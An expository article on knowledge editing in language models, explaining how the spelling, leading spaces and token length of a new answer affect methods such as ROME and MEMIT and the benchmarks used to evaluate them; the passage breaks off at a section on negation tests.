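# How the spelling and tokenization of a new answer affect knowledge editing and its evaluation

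## What a knowledge edit is and how an answer becomes tokens

Knowledge editing is a group of techniques for changing a large language model's answer to a particular factual question without retraining the model. A model learns facts from text during training, and they stay fixed afterwards, even when a president leaves office or a footballer changes clubs. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, explains that full retraining takes a great deal of computation and that plain further training on the new fact can damage what the model had already learned. An editing method, called an "editor" in this literature, is meant to change one fact and leave the rest alone.

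### The fact and its replacement

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (*s*, *r*, *o*) of subject, relation and object. To test whether a model holds the fact, they prompt it with the subject and relation and check how it continues. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", where the expected continuation is "Seattle". An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, which can be written as (*s*, *r*, *o* → *o*\*).

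The running example is an invented case in which a model completes "X is a citizen of" with "Portugal", and someone wants it to answer with the United States instead. The edit is (X, citizen of, Portugal → United States). The editing method receives the new object as text, called the target string, which here is "United States". The example also uses the United Kingdom as a wrong answer that shares its first word with the target.

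A country can have more than one name, though. "USA" and "America" are object aliases, other names for the same answer. (A subject alias, such as a nickname for X, changes the wording of the question instead.) The survey's formal definition allows for this by pairing each edit with a set of prompts that express the subject and relation, and a set of outputs that express the new object. Working definitions tend to be narrower. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) defines an edit as a prompt, a set of equivalent prompts, the old output and a single new output. Most problems with aliases arise because such a definition allows many wordings of the question but only one of the answer.

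### Editors that change the weights

Fine-tuning is the most direct way to change a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The editor continues training on the new fact until the target string becomes likely. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the new answer was more likely than the old one in every test of the edited statement, but the wrong answer was also more likely than the right one on nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. Capping the size of the weight changes prevented this damage, but the edit then carried over to only about 48% of rephrased prompts.

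Their own method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), rests on a finding about where the model retrieves facts. They corrupted the subject's name inside the model and restored the internal states one at a time, to see which of them brought the right answer back. The decisive early states lay in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. ROME therefore treats one weight matrix $W$ in such a layer as a lookup table, in which a key vector stands for the subject and a value vector for what the model recalls about it. The editor computes a key $k_*$ by averaging the model's activations over short texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the target string likely. Last, it changes the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

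$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \quad \text{so that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys already in use, which lets the update change their values as little as possible, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between the old value and the new one. The spelling of the answer affects the update only through the search for $v_*$.

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which extends the idea to thousands of facts by spreading the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). After 10,000 edits, the edited model gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases with MEMIT, compared with 21.0% with ROME applied repeatedly. Other weight editors, such as MEND, train a second network to predict the weight change.

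### Editors that use the prompt or a memory

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and supply the fact when someone asks. In the simplest version, the editor puts a sentence such as "X is a citizen of the United States" before the question. IKE (in-context knowledge editing) also adds three kinds of worked examples, described in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). COPY examples state the new fact, UPDATE examples state it in answer to a rephrased query, and RETAIN examples state a neighbouring fact that should not change, such as that another person is still Portuguese. If there are too many edits to fit in a prompt, a retrieval system can select the relevant ones. SERAC, an earlier memory-based editor, stores the edits in a cache. A classifier decides whether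 any stored edit applies to a question, and if one does, a separate model answers.

Prompt-based editing also works on models whose weights are not public, and on current evidence it is the stronger approach. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple retrieval baseline outperformed every weight editor tested, in every condition. The survey had set retrieval aside as unsuitable because it does not update the knowledge inside the model, but that may not matter to a user who only wants the right answer.

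An edit that puts the new fact in the prompt still has a target string. The 2026 in-context method trains a small network to choose the examples, and its main reward is 1 if the model's prediction equals the new target and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this reward is 0 for the prediction "USA" when the target is "United States".

### From text to tokens

A language model takes in and produces all text, including names, as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The most common scheme is byte-pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted from a data-compression technique. Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle other words.

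Their procedure starts from single characters. It counts all adjacent pairs of symbols in a text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a chosen number of times. In their toy example, the text contains only "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The procedure joins "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", and also "e" and a word-final "r". To tokenize a new word, the program splits it into characters and applies the learned merges. "Lower", which was not in the text, becomes "low" plus "er". Common words thus become single tokens, rare words stay in pieces, and a fixed vocabulary can still spell any word made of known characters.

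According to Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, byte-pair encoding underlies OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, Meta's first three Llama generations and Google's Gemma, among others. In GPT-2's vocabulary "the" is number 1169 and "thanks" is number 27547. The merges follow frequency and take no account of meaning, so nothing in the numbering links "USA" to "United" and "States". Any link has to come from what the model learned in training. (A leading space or a capital letter can change the tokens as well.)

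Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, the system picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model may well represent the United States internally as a single thing, but it outputs tokens, and no single output represents the country under all its names.

### The probability of a name

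The probability of a whole answer follows from the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{\ell} P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the answer so far. Suppose that a tokenizer splits "United States" into two tokens and keeps "USA" and "America" whole, and that an edited model gives these invented values after "X is a citizen of":

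| Answer | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.50 × 0.90 | 0.45 |
| USA | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| America | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Portugal | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| United Kingdom | 0.50 × 0.08 | 0.04 |

The model assigns a probability of 0.75 to the right country, but only 0.45 to the target string "United States". An answer that begins with the token "USA" cannot also begin with "United", and the probabilities for the first token sum to one. If an editor raises "United" from 0.50 to 0.95, at most 0.05 remains for "USA" and all other first tokens. The edit would score better on its target string while making another correct name less likely. The first token also doesn't rule out the United Kingdom, because the names of the two countries differ only at the second token.

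Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this competition between equivalent strings in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America and given the options "USA" and "Canada". It assigns more probability to "USA". When the first option is changed to "U.S. of A.", it assigns more probability to "Canada", even though "USA" and "U.S. of A." name the same country.

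The natural remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the names. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) describe this approach in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, but note that one rarely knows every name in the set. They also doubted that competition between names matters much in practice. When they gave instruction-tuned models the answer choices and two worked examples in the prompt, competition could have affected at most 5% of predictions on any of their three multiple-choice datasets. I don't expect this result to carry over to editing, because the prompt "X is a citizen of" doesn't show the model which names to use, as a list of choices does.

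The product gives the probability that the continuation begins with "United States". "United States of America" also begins this way, so adding the probabilities of these two aliases would count the longer one twice. Vieira and colleagues avoid this by also multiplying by the probability that the string ends at that point. Unusual token sequences can also produce the same string, such as "t" followed by "he" for "the", so the exact probability of a string is the sum over all the token sequences that produce it. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that this sum is intractable to compute in general, but estimates by sampling that most of the probability is on the tokenizer's standard sequence. The simple product is therefore a reasonable working measure.

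### What counts as a good edit

Researchers judge an edit mainly by three properties, under names that vary from paper to paper.

Reliability (also called "efficacy" or "accuracy") means that the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. If the new answer is "the United States", the model should complete "X is a citizen of" with "the United States".

Generality means that the model also gives the new answer when the question is worded differently, such as "Which country is X a citizen of?" *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the example of a model edited on the Mexican presidency, which should still answer "Claudia Sheinbaum" when asked "Who currently leads Mexico?"

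Locality (or "specificity") means that answers to unrelated questions stay as they were. Other Portuguese citizens should remain Portuguese.

Published definitions of reliability and generality treat aliases differently. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, reliability requires the output to equal one reference answer, while generality accepts any output from the set that expresses the new object. Ren and colleagues require a single reference answer for both, so a model that answers a rephrased question with an alias such as "USA" would meet the survey's definition of generality but not theirs. They list the handling of aliases under a fourth property, portability, alongside causal and reverse relations. Generality tests usually rephrase the question and keep the answer fixed, so a high score is no evidence about how an edit handles different names for the answer to the same question.

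Four datasets recur in this work, and Pohl and colleagues compare them:

- zsRE consists of factual questions with rephrased versions and unrelated questions as controls.
- CounterFact contains 21,919 deliberately false facts, chosen so that the model does not already favour the new answer.
- MQuAKE tests whether an edit carries through to questions that take several steps, such as who is married to the British prime minister after an edit has changed the prime minister.
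- RippleEdits tests further consequences of an edited fact and checks whether the model has forgotten things it could answer before.

The datasets also score answers differently, and Pohl and colleagues found that the choice of score can change which editor ranks first.

When an edit changes a person's citizenship from Portugal to "United States", does it also lead the model to answer "USA" and "America", or does it mostly raise the probability of two particular tokens? If the edited model answers "USA", should a test count that as correct?

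## How spelling, a leading space and casing change the target's tokens

A knowledge editor trains on token IDs, so a tokenizer must first convert a new answer like "United States" into them. The IDs depend on the spelling and on easily missed details such as a leading space. Two people who both supply "United States" as the new answer can therefore train a model on different tokens.

### Spaces and capitals are part of a token

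Most current tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. According to the source code of Captum, a library for interpreting models, GPT-2's tokenizer replaces each space with the character "Ġ" before splitting the text, so a token can include a space. In a class exercise from Calvin University, the text " I visited Muskegon" becomes "ĠI", "Ġvisited", "ĠMus", "ke" and "gon". Without the leading space, "visited" would be a different token with a different ID.

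Llama 2's tokenizer uses SentencePiece, which marks spaces with a low line. A word can have one token with this mark and another without it, and the two are easy to confuse. In a forum thread titled *Tokenizer mapping the same token to multiple token_ids*, a user of a SentencePiece tokenizer found that one word had two token IDs, 6029 and 5263. Only one token had the space mark, but the decoding function dropped it, so both printed as the same word. Anyone who checks an edit by reading decoded tokens can miss the difference.

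Capitalization also changes the tokens, because "USA" and "usa" contain different characters and so go through different merges. The resulting pieces can look arbitrary. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues give the example of "northeastern", which a tokenizer might cut into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Models still seem to understand such words, and the researchers hypothesize that early layers assemble the pieces into something like a word. That helps a model read a name, but to write the name it still has to generate every piece.

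The table gives likely splits for five ways of writing the new answer, where "␣" stands for a space and "+" separates tokens. The splits are illustrative, so anyone planning an edit should check them with the model's own tokenizer. The Llama 2 column shows splits for the string tokenized alone and omits the marker that opens a text.

| String | GPT-2 type | Llama 2 type | Recent large vocabulary |
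|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United + ␣States | ␣United + ␣States | United + ␣States |
| ␣United States | ␣United + ␣States | ␣ + ␣United + ␣States | ␣United + ␣States |
| USA | USA | ␣USA | USA |
| ␣USA | ␣USA | ␣ + ␣USA | ␣USA |
| U.S. | U + . + S + . | ␣U + . + S + . | U + .S + . |
| ␣U.S. | ␣U + . + S + . | ␣ + ␣U + . + S + . | ␣U + .S + . |
| usa | usa | ␣us + a | usa |
| ␣usa | ␣us + a | ␣ + ␣us + a | ␣usa |
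| America | America | ␣America | America |
| ␣America | ␣America | ␣ + ␣America | ␣America |

A name with fewer characters can take more tokens, as "U.S." does compared with "United States". A leading space can also change the number of tokens, as it does for "usa" in the GPT-2 column. The Llama 2 column differs because its tokenizer adds a space before any text it receives. If the text already starts with a space, the extra space becomes a separate token.

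### From the dataset field to the training sequence

The example requests published with ROME and MEMIT store the new answer as plain text, such as "football", with no space in front. A version of ROME's code written for an online demonstration shows what happens next. With a GPT-2-type tokenizer, the running example goes through these steps:

1. The code puts a space in front of the target, which gives "␣United States". A comment in the code notes that correct tokenization requires this space.
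2. The tokenizer encodes the target apart from the prompt, as "␣United" and "␣States".
3. The code sets aside the last target token, turns the others back into text and appends them to the prompt, which now reads "X is a citizen of United".
4. The tokenizer encodes this longer text, and the code matches the target tokens to its last positions. The model has to predict "␣United" after "of", and "␣States" after "␣United".
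5. The editor searches for a value vector that makes these two predictions likely, both for the plain prompt and for versions with some generated text in front.

Nothing in these steps changes the capitals or the spelling. If the dataset contains "usa", the model trains on the tokens of "usa".

The main part of the quantity that the search tries to reduce is the average loss per token. For a target of $\ell$ tokens,

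$$L = -\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

The code adds two smaller terms that limit side effects, and it ends the search early if the total falls below 0.05. Ignoring those terms, the search can stop at a lower probability when the target has more tokens, because the token probabilities multiply. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for a one-token target, 0.90 for two tokens and 0.82 for four.

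### Where prompt and target fail to join

The procedure works only if the target's tokens are the ones the model would use at that point in ordinary text. Encoding the prompt and the answer separately can break this condition. *Token healing*, a documentation page for Guidance, a library for controlling model output, gives an example with GPT-2's token IDs. Encoded together, "This is a fine day." becomes 1212, 318, 257, 3734, 1110, 13. If the prompt "This is a " ends in a space and the tokenizer encodes "fine day." separately, 220 and 38125 replace 3734. The text is the same, but the model receives a lone space (220) followed by a token for "fine" (38125) that normally appears without a space before it. Guidance recommends the joint encoding because it resembles the text the model learned from, and advises against ending a prompt with a space.

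A doubled space is just as easy to create. The demonstration code is meant to add a space only where one is missing, but it compares the whole target with a single space instead of checking the first character, so a target that already begins with a space gets another. Another editor's published code always inserts a space between prompt and target and encodes the two together rather than separately. This also doubles the space if the dataset field already includes one.

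Some tokenizers also add a special token to mark the start of a text. This token is harmless before a prompt, but the tokenizer also adds it to a target encoded on its own. Lut-hub (2024), in *Suggestions for PMET Method on Llama*, reported this problem to the maintainers of EasyEdit, a library that implements many editing methods. PMET is a variant of MEMIT that also optimizes the output of the attention layers. When Lut-hub used PMET to change Llama 2's answer to "What is the native language of Christiane Cohendy?" to "German", the start token ended up after the question mark. PMET was therefore training the model to answer "German" after a token that would not be there in use.

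Lut-hub's logs suggest that leaving the marker in made the search harder. With PMET, the target's average probability started at about 0.00002 and reached 0.0013 at the fourth logged step. With MEMIT, whose code removes the marker, it started at 0.0022 and reached 0.080. The methods differ in other ways, so the marker may not account for the whole gap. A maintainer replied that he would change the whole library to encode targets without special tokens, as the demonstration version of ROME already does.

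That setting doesn't remove the extra space from a Llama 2-type tokenizer, which treats the space as part of the text. *I blame the tokenizer* (2024) contains a workaround. Its code puts a globe emoji in front of each string before encoding it, checks that the first two tokens are a bare space and the emoji, and deletes both. The remaining tokens are the ones the string would have in the middle of a text. MEMIT's check deletes only a start marker or an unknown-token marker, so a bare space after the marker would stay in the target.

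Turning tokens back into text, as in step 3, can cause another error. If the decoder drops the leading space from "␣United", the training text becomes "X is a citizen ofUnited". The model then learns to produce "␣States" after a form of "United" that it would not normally generate there. These tokenizers come from the Transformers library, whose developers changed how the Llama tokenizer handles leading spaces in an update titled *fix the way we convert tokens to strings to keep leading spaces*, which they flagged as a breaking change. The same editing code may therefore train on different text depending on the library version. A one-token target avoids the error because step 3 has nothing to append.

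Padding can put even correct tokens at the wrong positions. To process several prompts together, the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until all are the same length. The demonstration code finds the answer by counting the real tokens from the left, which works only if the padding comes at the end. In *Got bad results using MEMIT to edit Qwen model*, a user reported that Qwen-14B, an Alibaba model, produced only exclamation marks on two of three prompts after being edited with MEMIT. The maintainers suggested padding on the right, and one prompt then gave the new fact, along with some invented material. They also pointed to other possible causes, such as settings meant for a smaller model, so padding may be only part of the explanation.

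Such errors can affect published comparisons as well as individual users. According to EasyEdit's change log, its maintainers updated a table of results in one of their papers in November 2024, after optimizing some methods and fixing computational bugs related to ROME and MEMIT. They did not link those bugs to tokenization in that entry.

### Answers that begin without a space

An edit can train the model on the right tokens for a plain sentence even though a chat reply uses different ones. In Llama 3's chat format, the model's turn opens with a header and two line breaks, and the answer follows directly. A published implementation of this format strips any spaces from the ends of a message before encoding it. A reply that consists of the country's name therefore begins with "United", whereas the edit trained the model to produce "␣United".

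ROME changes what the model recalls at the subject's name, so the later layers may well turn the new fact into either the token with a leading space or the one without. But training on "X is a citizen of" rewards only the token with the space, and a test with the same kind of prompt won't show whether the other token also became more likely.

Structured output has a similar effect. In JSON, which puts text values in quotation marks, the opening mark can merge with the start of the value, so that the mark and "London" form a single token. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) had to handle this in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, where they restricted a model to copying phrases from a text into JSON. They also had to allow for unusual token sequences, such as "Hel" and "lo" for "Hello", which a program that compares token numbers would reject although the text is correct.

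### How long real targets are

Most editing experiments use short targets, so they provide little evidence about longer names. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, counted the tokens in each new answer in CounterFact and each answer in KAMEL, a dataset built from Wikidata to test what models know about entities with longer names. They included the leading space in the count. The table shows their results for the tokenizers of Llama 3 and LLaDA, a masked diffusion model.

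| Target length | CounterFact, Llama 3 | CounterFact, LLaDA | KAMEL, Llama 3 | KAMEL, LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 20,534 | 20,442 | 8,686 | 8,815 |
| 2 tokens | 343 | 286 | 11,912 | 12,055 |
| 3 tokens | 0 | 149 | 11,072 | 11,187 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0 | 21,617 | 21,230 |
| Total | 20,877 | 20,877 | 53,287 | 53,287 |

With Llama 3's tokenizer, 98% of the CounterFact targets are a single token and none has more than two. Only 16% of the KAMEL targets are single tokens, and about 41% have at least four. Qwen2.5's tokenizer gives the same counts as Llama 3's for CounterFact and similar ones for KAMEL. The choice of tokenizer has only a small effect on these counts, though LLaDA's does split 149 of the CounterFact targets into three tokens.

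### Editing success by target length

To measure the effect of length, Park and Jo built a set of edits with targets of one to four tokens. They started from KAMEL facts with a single correct answer, covering 54 relations, and gave each fact a false but plausible new answer from the same relation. They compared models in pairs and kept a fact only if its old and new answers had the same number of tokens under both tokenizers of the pair. Otherwise, one model might have had to produce three tokens where the other needed two. They then sampled 200 of the remaining facts at each length.

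Each pair consists of an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right, and a masked diffusion model. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blank positions and predicts a token for each of them. It fills in the position it is most confident about, predicts the remaining ones again, and continues until none is blank. LLaDA and Dream are of this type, and Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5. Park and Jo edited all four models with MEMIT, which they adapted for the diffusion models, and measured how often the edited model produced the new answer:

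| Target length | Llama 3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 tokens | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 3 tokens | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 4 tokens | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

For the left-to-right models, the decline is about what we would expect when there are more tokens to get right. If Llama 3 got each token right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 92% of the four-token names, and it actually completed 89%. The same calculation for LLaDA gives 72%, but it completed only 27%. Three other pairs of models showed the same contrast. From one token to four, success fell by 9 to 18 percentage points in the left-to-right models and by 47 to 73 points in the diffusion models.

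Park and Jo traced the larger drop to a difference between training and use. Their adapted version of MEMIT trained the diffusion model to predict every target token while all the answer positions were blank. But when the model writes a two-token name, it predicts the second token with the first already in place, a situation the training did not include. They tested this on LLaDA, using edits after which the model predicted every token correctly from the blank state. Revealing one correct token made at least one of the remaining predictions wrong in 33% to 53% of cases, depending on length. Most failed answers were partly right. For the target "trance", which consists of "tr" and "ance", the outputs included "dance" and "trit".

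Also training on partly filled answers recovered much of the loss, raising success on four-token targets from 0.27 to 0.73 for LLaDA and from 0.34 to 0.80 for Dream. The corrected method also used more training steps, but those alone don't explain the gain, since LLaDA reached only 0.39 with the extra steps but without the partly filled answers. Left-to-right editors don't have this problem because they already train each token with the earlier ones in place (step 4 above).

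The comparison between models at a given length is well controlled, because both models in a pair received the same facts. The comparison across lengths is weaker, because the one-token facts cover only 18 relations and include many short country names, while the longer targets cover 34 or 35 relations, so some of the decline could come from harder facts. The experiment never tests the same answer under two names, so it can't establish that "USA" would be an easier target than "United States" for the same edit.

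Scoring also depends on length. Park and Jo limited each model's output to the number of tokens in the longer of the old and new answers, and counted a success if the target appeared in the output, ignoring case. In the running example, the limit would be two tokens. A model that continued "X is a citizen of" with "the United States", as English grammar requires, would reach the limit after "the United" and fail.

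### Why a benchmark of one-token targets hides the problem

The average score on CounterFact barely changes when an editor fails on longer names, because most targets are one token long. In a sample of 500 CounterFact edits, LLaDA succeeded on 443 of the 481 one-token targets but only 11 of the 19 longer ones. Its overall score was 0.91, compared with 0.92 for the one-token targets alone. Suppose instead that target lengths were distributed as in KAMEL, success rates matched those in the controlled test, and targets longer than four tokens did as well as four-token ones. LLaDA's overall score would then be about 0.46, while Llama 3's would still be about 0.92. Judged by CounterFact scores alone, the two models would seem about equally easy to edit.

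Results on RippleEdits are worse, even for Llama 3, an ordinary left-to-right model. Park and Jo tried 100 of the benchmark's edits about well-known entities, most of which have names several tokens long. MEMIT's edits passed the benchmark's initial check in 99 cases with Qwen2.5 but only 44 with Llama 3. They passed in 18 cases with LLaDA and 20 with Dream, which the correction raised to 58 and 70. Length can't be the only cause, given Qwen2.5's result, but the two left-to-right models had scored almost the same on CounterFact, with 0.99 for Llama 3 and 1.00 for Qwen2.5 in the 500-edit sample.

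One-token targets also can't reveal an edit that gets the start of the new name right and the rest wrong, such as one that produces "United Kingdom" instead of "United States". A benchmark with almost no two-token targets will therefore seldom detect this mistake.

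## What training on one spelling does to the other names of the answer

An editor given "United States" as its target string trains on that string alone. The edit may make "USA" and "America" more or less likely, and the training objective doesn't determine which. That depends on how the change inside the model affects tokens that the training didn't include.

### The quantity that ROME minimizes

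Meng and colleagues define ROME's search for a value vector as minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $z$ is a candidate vector, and $P_z$ gives the model's predictions when $z$ replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token. $P$ gives the predictions of the unchanged model, $p$ is the prompt and $o^*$ is the target string. For the running example, the search goes as follows:

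1. The model generates short random texts $x_j$, and the editor puts each one in front of "X is a citizen of". This favours a vector that works in many contexts. (The main text of the paper describes 50 such texts and its appendix 20.)
2. For each text, the editor inserts $z$ and computes the probability of "United States".
3. It averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The average is small only if the target is likely after every text.
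4. It adds a penalty for drift. The prompt $p'$ is "X is a", and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predictions after it have moved from the original ones.
5. An optimizer adjusts $z$ to reduce the total, for at most 20 steps, before the editor changes any weights.

The penalty is there because an edit can change how the model categorizes the subject. After one fine-tuning edit that changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus.

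When the target is "United States", split into two tokens, the loss has one term for each token. The first term raises the probability of "United" relative to every other possible first token, including "USA". The second term is computed with "United" already in place, so it raises the probability of "States" relative to continuations such as "Kingdom" and doesn't directly lower the probability of an answer that begins with "USA".

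No term contains another name for the country. The random texts vary what comes before the question, while the answer stays the same. The drift penalty could even work against a closely related word. If the unedited model gives "Portuguese" a high probability after "X is a", the penalty discourages an edit from lowering that probability, even though it should be lower under the new fact.

### The same term in other editors

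MEMIT searches for its value vectors in much the same way. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports that MEMIT's original code combines the plain prompt with five versions prefixed with random text. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, but this adds no new strings to train on.

Fine-tuning reduces $-\log P(o^* \mid p)$ without random texts or a drift penalty. Meng and colleagues tested a version that stops training when the loss reaches 0.03. MEND starts from the gradient of the same loss.

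These editors update the model differently, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, they share a main loss that makes one target likely after one prompt.

### How one name can push down another

A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits $s_t$ into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

Suppose that before the edit the model gives "Portugal" a probability of 0.60 after "X is a citizen of", "United" 0.05 and "USA" 0.05, with 0.30 left for all other tokens. (These values are invented.) Now suppose an edit raises only the logit of "United", until its probability is 0.90. The other tokens had 0.95 between them and now share 0.10, so each one shrinks by the same factor:

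$$P'(\text{USA}) = 0.05 \times \frac{1 - 0.90}{1 - 0.05} \approx 0.005$$

"USA" is now about a tenth as likely as before, although the edit was meant to make X a US citizen. The probability of "Portugal" has fallen by the same factor, to 0.063, and is still 12 times that of "USA".

The loss penalizes other names for the correct country in the same way as wrong answers. The derivative of $-\log P(\text{United})$ with respect to the logit of any other token $t$ is $P(t)$. If training acted directly on the logits, each step would lower the logit of "USA" by the same amount as that of a wrong first token with the same probability, such as "Spain".

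Real editors change many logits at once, however, because the last step of the model computes every logit from the same hidden vector $h$. The logit of token $t$ is roughly $s_t = u_t \cdot h$, where $u_t$ is the model's learned vector for that token. If an edit changes $h$ by $\delta$, the logit changes by $u_t \cdot \delta$. When the vectors for "United" and "USA" point in similar directions, an edit that raises one logit tends to raise the other. With ROME, the later layers also process the change before the model chooses a word, and they have learned from ordinary text to write a country's name in several ways.

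The last column of this table shows what happens if the edit raises the logit of "United" by 6.0 and that of "USA" by 3.3:

| First token | Before the edit | Only "United" rises | "United" and "USA" rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| USA | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| Portugal | 0.60 | 0.063 | 0.027 |
| All others | 0.30 | 0.032 | 0.013 |

"United" ends at 0.90 in both cases, so a test that measures only the target gives the same result for both. In this example, the logit of "USA" must rise at least half as much as that of "United" to keep the probability of "USA" from falling below 0.05.

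A fall in the probability of "USA" doesn't prove that the edit failed to reach it, either. Suppose another edit leaves "United" at 0.97, "USA" at 0.02 and the old answer, "Portugal", at 0.001. "USA" has dropped from 0.05, but it has gone from a twelfth as likely as "Portugal" to 20 times as likely. The ratio of an alias's probability to the old answer's is more informative than the alias's probability alone, because it doesn't depend on how much probability has moved to the target.

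### Does the edit install an entity or a string?

There are two simple accounts of what a successful edit does. On the entity account, the model now recalls the United States when it processes X, and the later layers choose a name that suits the sentence. On the string account, X's name has become a trigger for the tokens "United" and "States", with little connection to what the model knows about the country. The accounts make different predictions:

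| Test after the edit | Entity account | String account |
|---|---|---|
| "USA" compared with "Portugal" after "X is a citizen of" | "USA" gains on "Portugal" | The ratio hardly changes |
| "The capital of X's country is" | "Washington" becomes more likely | "Washington" gains little, and "United States" may appear |
| "X's profession is" | The answer stays the same | "United States" may appear |

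Under the entity account, each name should be about as likely for X as it is for another person, Y, whom the unedited model already treats as an American citizen. The names need not be equally likely. If the model usually writes "United States" for Y and seldom "USA", it should do the same for X. The accounts are extremes, and one edit could partly fit each.

Some text that Meng and colleagues collected from edited models supports the entity account. After a ROME edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model called one of his collaborators a "fellow physician" and credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, it placed Loch Lomond nearby. None of these words were in the target strings. These examples were selected, but the researchers also measured how closely the vocabulary of the generated text matched that of Wikipedia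 articles about things that really have the new property. For GPT-J, this score rose from 29.8 before editing to 43.0 with ROME, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 24.6. The articles contain the target word, so part of the rise may come from the model repeating it.

A related word is weaker evidence than an alias would be. A model could write more about medicine just because the word "medicine" has become likely, without having a general idea of Curie's new profession that it can express in different ways.

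### The target appears where it doesn't belong

A failure that Zhang and colleagues call "editing overfit" supports the string account. In their example, an edit changes the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. When asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the edited model answers "Steve Jobs".

To measure this, they built a benchmark called EVOKE from existing editing datasets. It includes 822 multi-hop questions, which combine the new fact with another one, and 458 questions about other facts concerning the same subject. It also asks about the same relation for other subjects, such as who founded Amazon. In all of these the target is a wrong answer. The table gives the average probabilities in percent for GPT-J:

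| Editor | Target, multi-hop | Correct answer, multi-hop | Target, other facts about the subject | Target, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 5.20 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning | 42.51 | 8.91 | 37.5 | 56.46 |
| ROME | 41.03 | 17.96 | 54.15 | 2.51 |
| MEMIT | 25.80 | 18.49 | 33.45 | 0.95 |

ROME made the target about 150 times as likely on multi-hop questions. The correct answer was more likely than the target on 94% of these questions before the edit, but on only 35% afterwards. The target often isn't the right kind of answer, such as a person's name for a question about a college.

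But ROME also more than tripled the probability of the correct answer. One edit in the benchmark changes the musician Spike Hughes's home city from London to Philadelphia. A multi-hop question is then which famous food people associate with his city, and the answer is cheesesteaks. A model that had only learned to output "Philadelphia" would not become more likely to give that answer, so the edit must also have linked Hughes to some of what the model knows about the city.

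Fine-tuning leaked the target into multi-hop questions about as much as ROME did, but it raised the correct answer only to 8.91%. It also produced the target for unrelated subjects, which ROME rarely did. The string account therefore seems to fit fine-tuning better than it fits ROME, and an alias test could well give different results for the two methods.

Even ROME's leaks don't show whether the edit installed the country or only the string "United States". ROME may write the country too strongly at the subject's name, so that the later layers name it whatever the question about X is. In that case "USA" would also appear in the wrong places, whereas an edit that installed only the string would leak only "United States". Zhang and colleagues recorded only the target string's probability, so their results fit both possibilities. Measuring the probability of "USA" on the same questions would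 help to distinguish them.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) test whether the words between the subject and the answer affect an edited model's output. One edit in their data changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then prompt the edited model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", after which "English" should be a poor continuation.

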